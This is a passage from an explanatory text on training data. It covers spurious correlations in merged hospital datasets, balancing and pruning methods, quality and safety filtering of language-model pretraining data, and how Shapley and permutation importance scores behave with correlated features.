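Extra data improved worst-group accuracy in the other 61 of Compton and colleagues' 108 comparisons. It almost always helped with cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and rarely with pneumonia, although the rates of both differed greatly between hospitals. Cardiomegaly was easier to detect, with a median worst-group accuracy of 36% against 16% for pneumonia. The researchers suggest that a network relies less on the hospital as a clue when it can detect the disease itself. They also point out that a hospital with few diseased patients may not provide enough examples for a network to learn the signs of disease, in which case the benefit of extra cases can outweigh the harm from the shortcut.

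Sources can also differ in ways that have nothing to do with shortcuts, and a simple calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose someone estimates a local average from 100 patients, in units where the standard deviation is 1. The expected squared error is 0.01. Adding 300 patients from elsewhere, whose true average is higher by b, changes the expected squared error to

0.0025 + (0.75 b)²

This is an improvement only if b is below about 0.12. With ten times as many patients from both places, the limit falls to about 0.04. A site with little data of its own can therefore benefit from sources that would make a larger site's model worse.

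Shen, Raji and Chen measured this trade-off in *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024), using models that predicted deaths in intensive care at 12 American hospitals. Each hospital contributed 1,500 patients for training and 400 for testing. Adding training data from hospital 443 raised the AUC by 0.08 at hospital 243 and lowered it by 0.01 at hospital 420.

To choose sources in advance, they trained a simple classifier to tell a candidate hospital's records from the local ones, and used its confidence as a measure of the distance between the two hospitals. For hospital 199, local data alone gave an AUC of 0.842. Adding data from the three closest hospitals raised it to 0.855, adding data from the three furthest lowered it to 0.826, and adding the same number of patients from a mixture of hospitals left it at 0.842.

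The method takes little computation, but it is a rough guide. Across all pairs of hospitals, the distance had a correlation of −0.30 with the change in AUC when a model trained at one hospital was used at another, so it accounts for about 9% of the variation. Differences in age, sex, race and death rates did not significantly predict the change. Adding data from the three closest hospitals also had inconsistent effects on worst-group accuracy, raising it from 58% to 83% at hospital 443 but lowering it from 75% to 50% at hospital 199, which Shen and colleagues attribute to small samples.

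### Balancing and reweighting the merger

The simplest repair is *subsampling*, which discards examples until the groups are balanced. Keeping 100 diseased and 100 healthy patients from hospital A, and 200 of each from hospital B, would remove the correlation between hospital and disease but leave only 600 of the 2,000 scans.

*Reweighting* keeps every scan and multiplies its contribution to the training loss by a weight. The following weights make disease independent of hospital while preserving the overall totals of 900 diseased and 1,100 healthy scans:

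| | Diseased | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| **Hospital A** | 4.5 | 0.61 |
| **Hospital B** | 0.56 | 2.75 |

Unequal weights have a cost, because a few heavily weighted scans now dominate the result. The usual measure is the *effective sample size*,

(Σw)² / Σw²

which is about 969 here. A weighted average over the 2,000 scans is roughly as precise as a plain average over 969. That is better than 600, but neither repair adds to the 100 diseased patients from A, and these are the patients that the merged model most often gets wrong.

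Compton and colleagues used a milder form of subsampling. They kept every patient from the hospital with more disease and discarded healthy patients from the other until the two rates matched. In the invented merger, this would keep all of B but only 100 diseased and 25 healthy patients from A, leaving 1,125 scans and a disease rate of 80% at both hospitals. The shortcut disappears, but the ideal model now uses B's low cut-off at both hospitals, so its worst-group accuracy is 62%, the same as with B alone. Matching the rates therefore removes the harm of the merger but doesn't necessarily improve on using B alone.

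Their results fit this. In the 47 cases where adding a second hospital's data had made the model worse, balancing the merged data improved the model in 45, but only 33 of those 45 balanced models beat the one trained on a single hospital. In the 61 cases where the second hospital had helped, balancing made the model worse in 26, probably because it discarded data. Overall, models trained on balanced data from two hospitals did worse than single-hospital models in 27% of comparisons, or 16% when all training sets were the same size.

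Lost data therefore explains only some of the failures. Balancing makes disease independent of hospital across the whole training set, but not necessarily among scans that look alike. Suppose a hazy patch can come from the disease or from an old scanner at A. Among scans with a hazy patch, those from A are less likely to show disease, because the scanner may have caused the patch. A network trained on the balanced set therefore still benefits from guessing the hospital, and the guess can mislead it elsewhere. Earlier theory that Compton and colleagues cite predicts such failures when the image does not fully reveal the hospital. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), and the activations of the networks for that disease revealed the hospital least reliably, at 93% against 99%. This agrees with the theory, but a single disease is only weak evidence for it.

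No weighting scheme can help if a group is empty. If A had sent only scans of healthy patients and B only scans of diseased ones, there would be no diseased patients from A or healthy patients from B to give more weight to, and the builders would have to collect new scans.

### Why large networks can defeat reweighting

A network with enough parameters can fit every training example, including the exceptions to the shortcut. It can then push the logistic loss on every example towards zero by scaling up its outputs. Multiplying a loss by 4.5 makes little difference once the loss is close to zero.

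Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, analyze this for a linear model with enough input features to separate the training data perfectly. As training continues, the model approaches the same boundary with or without the example weights. This boundary is the *max-margin classifier*, which keeps the nearest training examples as far away as possible.

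They explain this boundary's tendency to follow the shortcut in terms of memorisation. A large model can fit an exception using that example's random details, but this requires larger parameters. The max-margin solution has the smallest parameters that fit the data, so it tends to follow a rule with few exceptions. In the merged hospitals, the hospital-only rule has 300 exceptions among 2,000 scans. The lung score alone misclassifies 16% of scans, or about 317, so it has no advantage. In the balanced set of 600, the hospital-only rule still has 300 exceptions, but the lung score has only about 95. Unlike reweighting, subsampling changes which rule requires less memorisation.

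They tested this on the celebrity portraits, where blond men are the rare group. With reweighting, the worst-group error was 25.6% for their smallest network and above 60% for networks large enough to fit all the training data. A large network trained on a balanced subset of only 3.4% of the portraits had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Its average error was 11.1%, about the same as the small network's 11.3%. In simulations, larger models stopped doing worse on the rare groups once the groups were equal in size, or once the researchers removed the spurious signal.

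In practice, training stops before the network reaches the limit, so the network can still benefit from the weights. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compares methods on four standard tasks: Waterbirds, the portraits, contradiction between sentences, and toxic comments. It tries each method with 50 random settings of its training options. The methods include group DRO, which minimizes the loss of the worst group, and Just Train Twice, which trains briefly and then starts again with extra copies of the examples that the first model got wrong. The table shows worst-group accuracy averaged over the four tasks. The last column uses settings chosen by average accuracy, as someone without any group labels would have to choose them.

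| Method | Needs group labels for training | Settings chosen by worst group | Settings chosen by average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Reweighting answers | No | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Subsampling answers | No | 69.6% | 45.2% |
| Reweighting groups | Yes | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Subsampling groups | Yes | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5% | 65.6% |

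Reweighting by group did almost as well as subsampling, but only with careful early stopping, while subsampling stayed stable in long training runs. Subsampling was about seven times faster than group DRO. Group DRO's lead came entirely from the sentence task, where it scored 78.0% and the next best method scored 69.6%.

Results differ more between the columns than between most of the methods. Ordinary training with settings chosen by worst-group performance beat every method whose settings were chosen by average performance. Group labels are therefore more useful on a small validation set than on the training data, as Idrissi and colleagues conclude.

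### Why throwing data away can help

Standard learning theory predicts that a smaller training set gives a larger error, but subsampling can reduce worst-group error. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) explains this through the most extreme examples in each group. A max-margin boundary depends only on the examples nearest to it, and a larger group tends to contain more extreme examples.

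Suppose a measurement has a standard deviation of 1 and is centred on −4 in healthy patients and +4 in diseased ones. The fairest boundary is at 0. Among 10,000 healthy patients, the highest value will on average be 3.85 above the centre, at −0.15. Among 100 diseased patients, the lowest will on average be 2.51 below the centre, at 1.49. The max-margin boundary is midway between them, at 0.67, and misses disease about fourteen times as often as a boundary at 0. Discarding all but 100 of the healthy patients returns the boundary to 0 on average.

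The benefit depends on how the data are distributed. If the measurement were spread evenly over a fixed range, the most extreme of 100 patients would already be close to the end of the range, and adding another 9,900 would hardly move the boundary. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove both results for linear classifiers on data that a boundary can separate perfectly. They extend the results to groups within a class, where the imbalance tilts the boundary as well as shifting it, and report supporting experiments on Waterbirds and the celebrity portraits.

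### Which examples carry the shortcut?

Subsampling usually discards examples at random. A more selective method could remove fewer if only some examples cause the model to learn the shortcut. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, tested this by drawing a line through 100 training images of one class (2% of that class and 0.2% of the training set) and adding the same line to test images of another class. When the marked training images were the 100 hardest for an earlier network to classify, the new network misclassified nearly all the marked test images. When they were the 100 easiest, it made almost no such errors. In the second case, the network relied on the line early in training but later stopped.

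This fits the account of margins in the previous section. An easy image gets a large margin from its core feature and soon stops affecting the weights. A hard image keeps producing error, which the model can quickly reduce by using the line. In the merged hospitals, the corresponding scans would be those of diseased patients at B with barely visible signs in the lungs.

They also trained a network to tell men from women in portraits where 10% of the men and none of the women wore glasses. Removing the hardest tenth of the men with glasses, about 1% of the training set, greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses. Removing the easiest 97% of the men with glasses made no difference.

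Examples that teach a shortcut have to be removed before training. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) tested approximate data-deletion methods on networks that had already learned a rare shortcut. One method continued training without the examples that taught it for 70 epochs (passes through the data), as long as the original training. The networks still relied on the shortcut about as much as before.

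### When nobody has labelled the groups

Data merged from several hospitals is easier to rebalance than most, because someone usually knows which hospital each scan came from. Often nobody has recorded the spurious feature, so the model's builders can only guess which examples contradict it.

Mulchandani and Kim propose discarding the hardest examples of each class without using group labels. This worked on their portraits with glasses, where the shortcut was weak enough that examples with glasses were no easier than the rest. On Waterbirds, where the shortcut is strong, it would strengthen the correlation. The background makes most of those images easy, so the hardest ones are largely exceptions, such as waterbirds on land. For data with a strong shortcut, they use group labels and remove hard examples only from the groups that follow the shortcut. This gave a worst-group accuracy of 90.9%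 on Waterbirds and 75.9% on the sentence task. They describe both results as state of the art, although their own comparison lists 77.7% for group DRO on the sentence task.

Researchers who want smaller training sets to train faster often do the reverse and keep the hardest examples. A small subset chosen to stand in for the full training set is called a *coreset*. In *DROP*, Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) found that existing data-pruning methods can produce highly biased classifiers. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined the problem on ten datasets with known shortcuts, using five ways of scoring examples and five rules for choosing among them. To measure a shortcut's strength, they divided the spurious feature's frequency within a class by its overall frequency and took the largest such ratio.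 For the merged hospitals this ratio is 1.78, because 89% of diseased patients and 50% of all patients come from B.

Keeping the easiest examples, as judged by a trained network's errors, strengthened the shortcut correlation in the subset, and keeping the hardest weakened it. But a weaker correlation did not reliably give a better model. The table shows worst-group accuracy after training on 40% of the data.

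| Dataset | Random | Balanced by group | Hardest | Easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 83.3% | 74.6% | 30.2% |
| MetaShift (photographs) | 73.8% | 78.5% | 78.5% | 58.6% |
| Toxic comments | 77.4% | 72.0% | 63.0% | 43.2% |
| Hair colour in portraits | 58.9% | 71.1% | 38.3% | 79.0% |

On the portraits, the easiest examples gave the best result and the hardest gave the worst. On the toxic comments, a random subset did better than one balanced with the true group labels, although the researchers had intended the balanced subset as an upper bound.

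Models trained on very small subsets of hard examples performed badly, even when those subsets had the weakest correlation. The hardest examples include mislabelled and highly unusual ones, and a small subset has few other examples to offset them. Even in subsets with the same number of examples from each group, choosing each group's hardest examples gave worse results than choosing at random, which confirmed that difficulty itself was part of the problem. Leaving out the hardest 3% of all examples fixed some of the worst failures in small subsets, though it slightly strengthened the shortcut.

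When groups are unlabelled, Dharmasiri and colleagues recommend keeping the hardest examples, and enough of them that a model trained on the subset is at least as accurate as one trained on a random subset of the same size. Mulchandani and Kim recommend nearly the opposite, and either can be right, depending on how strong the shortcut is. When the shortcut is strong, the hard examples are mostly exceptions to it and worth keeping, but when it is weak, they include the examples from which the model learns it. Someone without group labels usually can't tell which case applies, so neither rule is safe without at least a small test set with group labels.

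Scores that measure how far an example lies from typical examples in a pretrained network's activations are less risky in this respect. On the more realistic datasets, they identified the exceptions hardly better than chance, so selecting examples by these scores left the correlation roughly unchanged and would not repair it either.

Other recent methods try to avoid needing group labels. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, use signs of memorisation to choose data. Le et al. (2025), in *Out of Spuriousity*, leave the data unchanged and extract a smaller network from the trained one, keeping the parts that respond to the class and not to the spurious feature. They report worst-group accuracy competitive with methods that use group labels, which fits the earlier finding that a network relying on a shortcut has often learned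 the core feature too.

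## Does filtering the training data of language models help?

Rebalancing requires knowing which group each example belongs to. The text that language models learn from rarely comes with such labels, and there is too much of it to label by hand. Developers mostly filter it instead, using programs that score each document and discard the low-scoring ones. Filtering helps when there is more good text than they have the compute to train on, but recent experiments suggest it can do harm when text is the scarcer resource.

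### From web pages to a training set

A language model learns by predicting the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Researchers call this stage *pretraining*. Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots that began in 2007. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe how they turned 96 of these snapshots into a training set called FineWeb. They tested their choices by training models of 1.7 billion parameters that differed only in their data. The process had four steps:

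1. *Extraction* takes the readable text out of each page's code and leaves out menus and other boilerplate.
2. *Basic filters* drop adult sites, pages that a classifier does not recognise as English, and pages with a lot of repetition. About 36 trillion tokens remained.
3. *Deduplication* removes copies and near-copies. This left 20 trillion tokens.
4. *Further rules* drop pages that look badly written, such as those where no more than 12% of the lines end in punctuation. The finished set has 15 trillion tokens.

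Finding near-copies among billions of pages takes a trick called MinHash. It gives every document 112 short fingerprints calculated from its five-word sequences. Let s be the overlap between two documents, meaning the share of all their distinct five-word sequences that appear in both. Any one fingerprint then matches with probability s. FineWeb sorts the fingerprints into 14 groups of 8 and counts two documents as duplicates if all 8 match in at least one group, which happens with probability

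1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

This is 5% for an overlap of one half, 77% for three quarters and over 99.9% for nine tenths.

More thorough deduplication produced worse training data. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots together, working from newest to oldest, which left only 4 trillion tokens. Models trained on this set were hardly better than models trained without deduplication. In a snapshot from 2013, this procedure deleted about 90% of the text, and a model trained on the deleted text did better than one trained on the remainder, which had more advertisements and lists of keywords. This is probably because good pages stay online and get copied, so duplication is correlated with quality. The researchers settled on deduplicating each snapshot separately.

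Builders may also add other sources, such as Wikipedia, books and code, and choose what share of the training text comes from each source.

### The case for filtering

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a testbed that fixes the training recipe and varies only the data. Its largest pool contains 240 trillion tokens extracted from Common Crawl. The table compares ways of filtering the text further after the basic rules have been applied, using models with 1.4 billion parameters. The score is an average over 22 tasks, scaled so that guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 100.

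| Further filter | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5 |
| Keep the 20% of pages with the highest link-based ranking | 26.1 |
| Remove documents with similar meanings | 27.1 |
| Ask a language model whether each document is helpful | 28.6 |
| Keep text that a small language model predicts well | 29.0 |
| Keep text that a simple word-based classifier rates highly | 30.2 |

Two of these filters did worse than no filtering. The best was one of the simplest, a classifier trained to tell good examples from random web pages. The choice of good examples mattered a great deal. Models with 7 billion parameters scored 35.7 when the examples came from Wikipedia and 41.0 when they came from written answers to instructions and popular posts on a forum for simple explanations. Keeping the top 20% of documents instead of the top 10% lowered the score from 41.0 to 38.7. Li and colleagues also found that human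 judgements of quality were of limited use in choosing training data.

The final filtered set has 3.8 trillion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on it, plus some mathematics and code, answered 64% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Meta's Llama 3 8B, trained with 6.6 times as much compute, scored 66%. In a smaller training run, removing MMLU questions from the training text did not lower the model's score, so leaked answers probably do not explain the result.

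Adding other sources to web text improved scores only when the web text was less well filtered. When Wikipedia, books, code and similar sources made up a third of the training text, scores rose by 1.4 to 2.2 points for three older web datasets but fell by 1.2 points for the new one. As with the hospitals, the value of an extra source depends on what the training set already contains.

Penedo and colleagues filtered FineWeb for educational value. They had a language model rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings, and kept pages scoring at least 3. The result, FineWeb-Edu, has 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the original. A model trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, compared with 33% for a model trained on the same number of tokens from FineWeb. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the scores were 57% and 46%.

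These gains arose partly because the filter favored material similar to the tests. The rating instructions targeted grade-school and middle-school material, and the benchmarks that improved most are exams. FineWeb-Edu contains more about education and history than FineWeb, and less about business, entertainment and travel. The model trained on it predicted Wikipedia, academic papers and code better, but ordinary web pages and social media worse. The filter therefore changed the training set's composition as well as its quality, and someone building a model to chat about films might prefer the unfiltered version.

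More recent filters still show an advantage, though a smaller one. *TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) groups documents with similar meanings into a tree of clusters. A language model rates up to 100 sampled pieces of text from a cluster. The method keeps the whole cluster if the ratings are clearly high and discards it if they are clearly low. Otherwise, it moves down to the smaller clusters inside. The language model has to rate less than 10% of the text.

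One study trained versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million to 4 billion parameters on 172 billion tokens. Filtering improved results on eight benchmarks by an average of 1–5% in relative terms, which would raise a score of 40% to between 40.4% and 42%. When the filtering prompt asked about educational value, the gain was 14% on ARC but only 0.9% on questions about social situations. The "unfiltered" data came from FineWeb and two other public datasets whose makers had already filtered them, so the experiment measures the benefit of a second filter and does not test training on the raw web.

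### Training on everything

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, did test that. They asked how good a model could become on a fixed pool of text if compute were no object. For each dataset, they varied the size of the model and the length of training, and took the best result:

L*(D) = the minimum of the loss over model size M and training steps N

The *loss* is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. A loss of 3.37 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 29.

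They could not afford to train on all of Common Crawl, so they drew random pools of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from the DataComp-LM extract and trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters. On the smallest pool, they compared the full text with five filtered versions:

| Filter | Share of the pool kept |
|---|---|
| Contains at least two common English words such as "the" or "of" | 50.4% |
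| Has little repetition | 45.3% |
| A classifier recognises it as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb: these rules and similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline: RefinedWeb rules, deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

With little compute, the unfiltered pool gave the worst results. The 15-million-parameter model seemed unlikely ever to do better on it than on data from any of the four looser filters. But with enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered pool than on any of the five filtered versions, and larger models reached that point sooner. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered pool.

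This result is more striking because the test text resembles what filters are designed to keep. It came from an English web dataset, a collection of synthetic educational writing, and FineWeb-Edu. Results on three question-answering benchmarks were noisier but showed roughly the same trends.

The strictest filter kept only 2.1% of the 670 million tokens, or about 14 million, which may have been too small a dataset for a fair comparison. The researchers therefore repeated that comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text, more than the RefinedWeb version contained, and the unfiltered pool still gave better results.

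They then added two kinds of junk documents: random strings drawn from 10,000 invented words of three to eight letters, and real web pages, new to the pool, with their words shuffled. Both kinds harmed the smallest model. At 330 million parameters, models trained with shuffled pages overtook the model trained on the clean pool alone after about 11 billion training tokens. The exception was the model trained on eight times as much shuffled text as clean text, which was still improving when training stopped. Random strings mostly did not help, but they did less harm to larger models.

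Shuffled pages can help because they still show which words occur together. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still contains both "France" and "Paris". The benefit disappeared for the first token of a document, where the model has no evidence of whether the text will be shuffled.

### When is text scarcer than compute?

A small training budget covers only a fraction of the available text, so every poor document takes the place of a better one. Once the budget is large enough to train on all the good text several times, a poor document replaces only another repetition of a good one.

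*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports an experiment in which training on the top 1% of documents by quality worked better at first than training on the next 9%. By 30 billion tokens, training had repeated the smaller set so often that the model trained on it had a loss of 2.80, compared with 2.33 for the model trained on the larger set.

This also explains an apparent conflict with DataComp-LM, whose results seem to rule out a crossover. Li and colleagues compared ten datasets at several scales, and their ranking with small models closely matched their ranking at 7 billion parameters, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.98. Text never became scarce in these experiments, because the pool grew along with the training budget. At every scale, the pool held about 57 times as many tokens as the training run used, so a filter that kept 1.6% of it left enough for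 almost one full pass.

Large models can need more training data than a filtered dataset contains. A common rule of thumb recommends 20 training tokens per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters would need 20 trillion tokens, or more than five passes over the 3.8 trillion in DCLM-Baseline. Mohri and colleagues cite earlier work in which the benefit of repetition began to fall after about four passes. Deduplication makes the shortage worse. In *InfoLaw* (2026), removing duplicates across all Common Crawl snapshots reduced 15 trillion English tokens to 3.7 trillion. The paper also reports that the usual formulas for predicting a model's loss from its compute work well without repeated data but have serious limitations when data is repeated.

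It is much less certain when training on all of Common Crawl would be worthwhile. In Mohri and colleagues' experiments with a 1-billion-parameter model, the unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass over a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten passes over 10 billion. A pool 15 times larger needed about 150 times as much training. Larger models needed fewer passes, while an 80-million-parameter model never caught up on the largest pool.

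They extend these trends to the full 240 trillion tokens and predict a crossover at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. They get similar totals whether they assume four passes over the data or 600 training tokens per parameter. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the first assumption implies a model with about 170 trillion parameters and the second about 17 trillion. The total is some 2,000 times the largest training run they cite an estimate for, and ten times the figure in one forecast for 2030. The trend lines fit the measurements closely, but the prediction extends them to a pool 24,000 times larger than any in the experiments.

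The researchers list several other limits. They trained only standard dense networks, and they didn't give some data more weight, change the mix during training or do any further training afterwards. Their pool predates 2023 and probably contains little text written by AI. It also contains few duplicates, because a random sample of 10 billion tokens would usually include no copy of even a page that appears 100 times in the full pool. Training on all of Common Crawl would involve far more repetition. The researchers expect filtering to remain important wherever compute is the bottleneck, as it still is for most people who train models.

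### Low quality and misleading correlations

This doesn't mean that a large model can safely train on any data. Mohri and colleagues distinguish unusual inputs, which a large model can learn to treat separately, from inputs paired with wrong answers. For example, a model that reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough will presumably learn the error.

They give a simple model of when a filter helps. Suppose that a model answers a question by taking a vote among similar training examples, of which a share p give the right answer. If the filter keeps a share k_r of the right examples and k_w of the wrong ones, the right answer's share of the vote becomes

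p·k_r / (p·k_r + (1 − p)·k_w)

Filtering raises the share of right examples only if it keeps a smaller fraction of the wrong examples (k_w) than of the right ones (k_r). If the share starts at p = 0.9, a filter that keeps half of the right examples and a quarter of the wrong ones raises it to 0.95. A very strict filter that keeps 1% of the right examples and 2% of the wrong ones lowers it to 0.82, even though it discards nearly all the wrong examples.

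Researchers searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and had a language model classify them, to see whether the crawl contains many wrong answers. In every subject, pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered pages contradicting it by more than ten to one, though most pages did neither. This is reassuring about textbook facts, but the researchers call the study very brief, and we can infer little from it about topics where popular opinion is wrong.

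A misleading correlation is a different problem, because it can arise even when every document is accurate and well written. In the merged hospitals, all the scans had correct labels, and the problem came from the proportions. A large model can tolerate random strings because it can recognise them as a separate kind of text. With the hospital scans, recognising the source is what makes the shortcut possible, so extra capacity does not prevent it, as Sagawa and colleagues found with reweighted data. Average loss, the main measure in Mohri and colleagues' experiments, would not reveal this failure.

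Quality filters do not remove these correlations either, and they can introduce new ones. Penedo and colleagues checked which words occurred together and found that religious terms were associated with dating in FineWeb, as in "christian dating". FineWeb-Edu had fewer such associations, but "man" was associated with "king" and "woman" with "pregnancy", as one might expect from texts on history and health. Quality scores do not measure these associations, so a developer worried about what a model will associate with women would have to measure that directly.

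### Filtering to withhold a capability

Some filters are meant to make a model worse at one subject, usually because the knowledge could be dangerous. But useful knowledge often occurs in the same documents.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep models from learning material that serves as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological threats. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more high-quality and specialised material. Their filter first flags documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist. The strong version discards all flagged documents, which removes 8.4% of documents in the first stage of training and 9.4% in the second. The weak version uses a classifier in the second stage to select which flagged documents to remove, and removes 5.0% there. Filtering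 added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

The unfiltered model answered about half of the questions on the target subject correctly. The filtered models scored near chance, and at chance when the questions were in a fill-in-the-blank format. Tests of general knowledge and language showed no clear overall loss. EleutherAI, the research group that led the work, reports in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that the strong filter slightly lowered the MMLU score. The team was surprised that removing nearly a tenth of the data did so little harm.

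The general abilities probably survived because a model can learn them from many other documents, while specialised facts appear in only a few. To keep the share of scientific text about the same in the weak version, the researchers also replaced the documents removed from the second stage with others that contained blocked terms but that the classifier had approved.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to preserve more of the related knowledge by removing individual tokens. Their test case was withholding medicine while preserving biology, a closely related subject. To see why the unit of filtering matters, suppose a collection has 100 medical articles, each with 300 words of medicine and 200 of biology, and 40 biology articles, each with 500 words of biology. Passing remarks in other documents add 4,500 words of medicine.

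| Method | Medicine remaining | Biology lost |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the medical articles | 13% | 50% |
| Delete individual words, with 10% errors | 10% | 10% |

A model can learn from even brief passages. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in those documents.

Researchers trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu. They filtered medical tokens either by replacing them with a placeholder or by leaving them readable but not training the model to predict them. At the same loss on medical text, filtering tokens harmed performance on biology less than filtering whole documents. The largest model trained with placeholders predicted medical text so poorly that a model trained on unfiltered data could match it with about 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the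 fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no noticeable effect on other non-medical subjects.

The effect grew with model size, whereas the benefit of quality filtering shrank as models grew in Mohri and colleagues' experiments. Both results make sense if larger models learn more from the text a filter would discard. Filtering would then deprive larger models of more, which is a drawback when the aim is a generally better model but is intended when the aim is to withhold something.

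Filtering out whole subjects still has limits. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, filtered models could use the missing knowledge almost as well as unfiltered ones when the relevant passage was in the prompt. Filtering also seems unsuited to changing a model's general tendencies. In earlier studies, removing toxic text sometimes made models less reliable at resisting harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small part of the data, but not for behaviour that requires no particular knowledge.

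Rathi and Radford trained models to decline medical questions, which they had expected filtering to make harder. The token-filtered models, which had learned with placeholders, declined such questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without declining many more ordinary requests. Models trained on filtered documents declined ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The researchers think the token-filtered models were distinguishing familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Consistent with this, probes on filtered models could tell medical text from other text nearly as well as probes on an unfiltered model, but were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease.

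When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter cut-off can make up for a poor classifier, but it also removes more text that the model needs for other subjects. Rathi and Radford caution that models much larger than theirs might learn a withheld subject from the few examples the filter misses.

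## What do feature-importance scores mean when inputs are correlated?

Balancing and filtering change the data before training, but someone who receives a finished model has to examine it after training, usually starting with which input features it relies on. When features are correlated, there are two reasonable ways to remove one and see what changes, and they can give very different importance scores for the same model.

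### Permutation importance

Breiman introduced *permutation importance* in 2001 for random forests, which are models that average the predictions of many decision trees. The method shuffles the values of one input feature among the examples, leaves everything else in place, and measures how much worse the predictions become:

importance of feature j = (1/n) Σ [ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with feature j shuffled)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) ]

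Here f is the model, L is the loss and n is the number of examples. A score of zero means the model predicts just as well from scrambled values of the feature as from real ones. The method needs no retraining and works with any model.

In the earlier example, the target is y = x1, and x2 doesn't affect the target but has a correlation ρ of 0.9 with x1. For a model with weights (1, 0), shuffling x1 raises the mean squared error from 0 to 2, and shuffling x2 changes nothing. For the weights (0.526, 0.474), which gradient descent reached after one step, shuffling x1 raises the error by 0.60 and shuffling x2 raises it by 0.40. Permutation importance therefore distinguishes a model that relies on x1 alone from one that relies on both features.

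### The Shapley value

The *Shapley value* explains a single prediction. It comes from game theory, where Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to divide a team's winnings among its players. For a model with M features, the score of feature j is

φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not include j, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the expected output when only those features are known. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) explains the formula in terms of players who join a team one at a time, each demanding the amount they add to the total. A player's Shapley value is the average of these demands over all possible joining orders.

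The scores for one prediction add up to the difference between that prediction and the average prediction. For example, if a model estimates drivers' chances of crashing, one driver's scores add up to the difference between that driver's estimated chance and the average estimate.

### Two ways to remove a feature

A model needs a value for every input feature, so calculating v(S) means filling in the features outside S. The *marginal* method draws their values from the whole dataset, regardless of the values of the features in S. The *conditional* method draws them only from cases that match those values. If S includes a person's weight but not their body mass index, the marginal method may pair a heavy person with a very low index, while the conditional method uses only values plausible at that weight.

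Consider the model (1, 0) and the input (1, 1). The average prediction is 0 and the prediction for this input is 1. Knowing only x1 gives an expected output of 1 under both methods. Knowing only x2 gives 0 under the marginal method, because x1 averages 0 over the whole dataset, but 0.9 under the conditional method, because x1 averages 0.9 among cases with x2 = 1. With two features, the score for x2 is

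φ2 = ½ [v({2}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1, 2}) − v({1})]

The marginal score for x2 is therefore 0 and the conditional score is 0.45. The same calculation for two other models gives:

| Weights | Marginal scores | Conditional scores | Prediction for (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.55, 0.45) | 1 |
| (0.526, 0.474) | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.05 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.45, 0.55) | −1 |

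The conditional scores hardly distinguish the three models, although their predictions differ completely once x1 and x2 part company. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives a general formula for two correlated features:

φ1 = w1·x1 + (ρ/2)(w2·x1 − w1·x2)

The formula for φ2 is the same with the two features swapped. At the input (1, 1), the gap between the conditional scores is 1 − ρ times the gap between the weights, or a tenth of it here. The same factor, 1 − ρ, made gradient descent slow to correct the weights.

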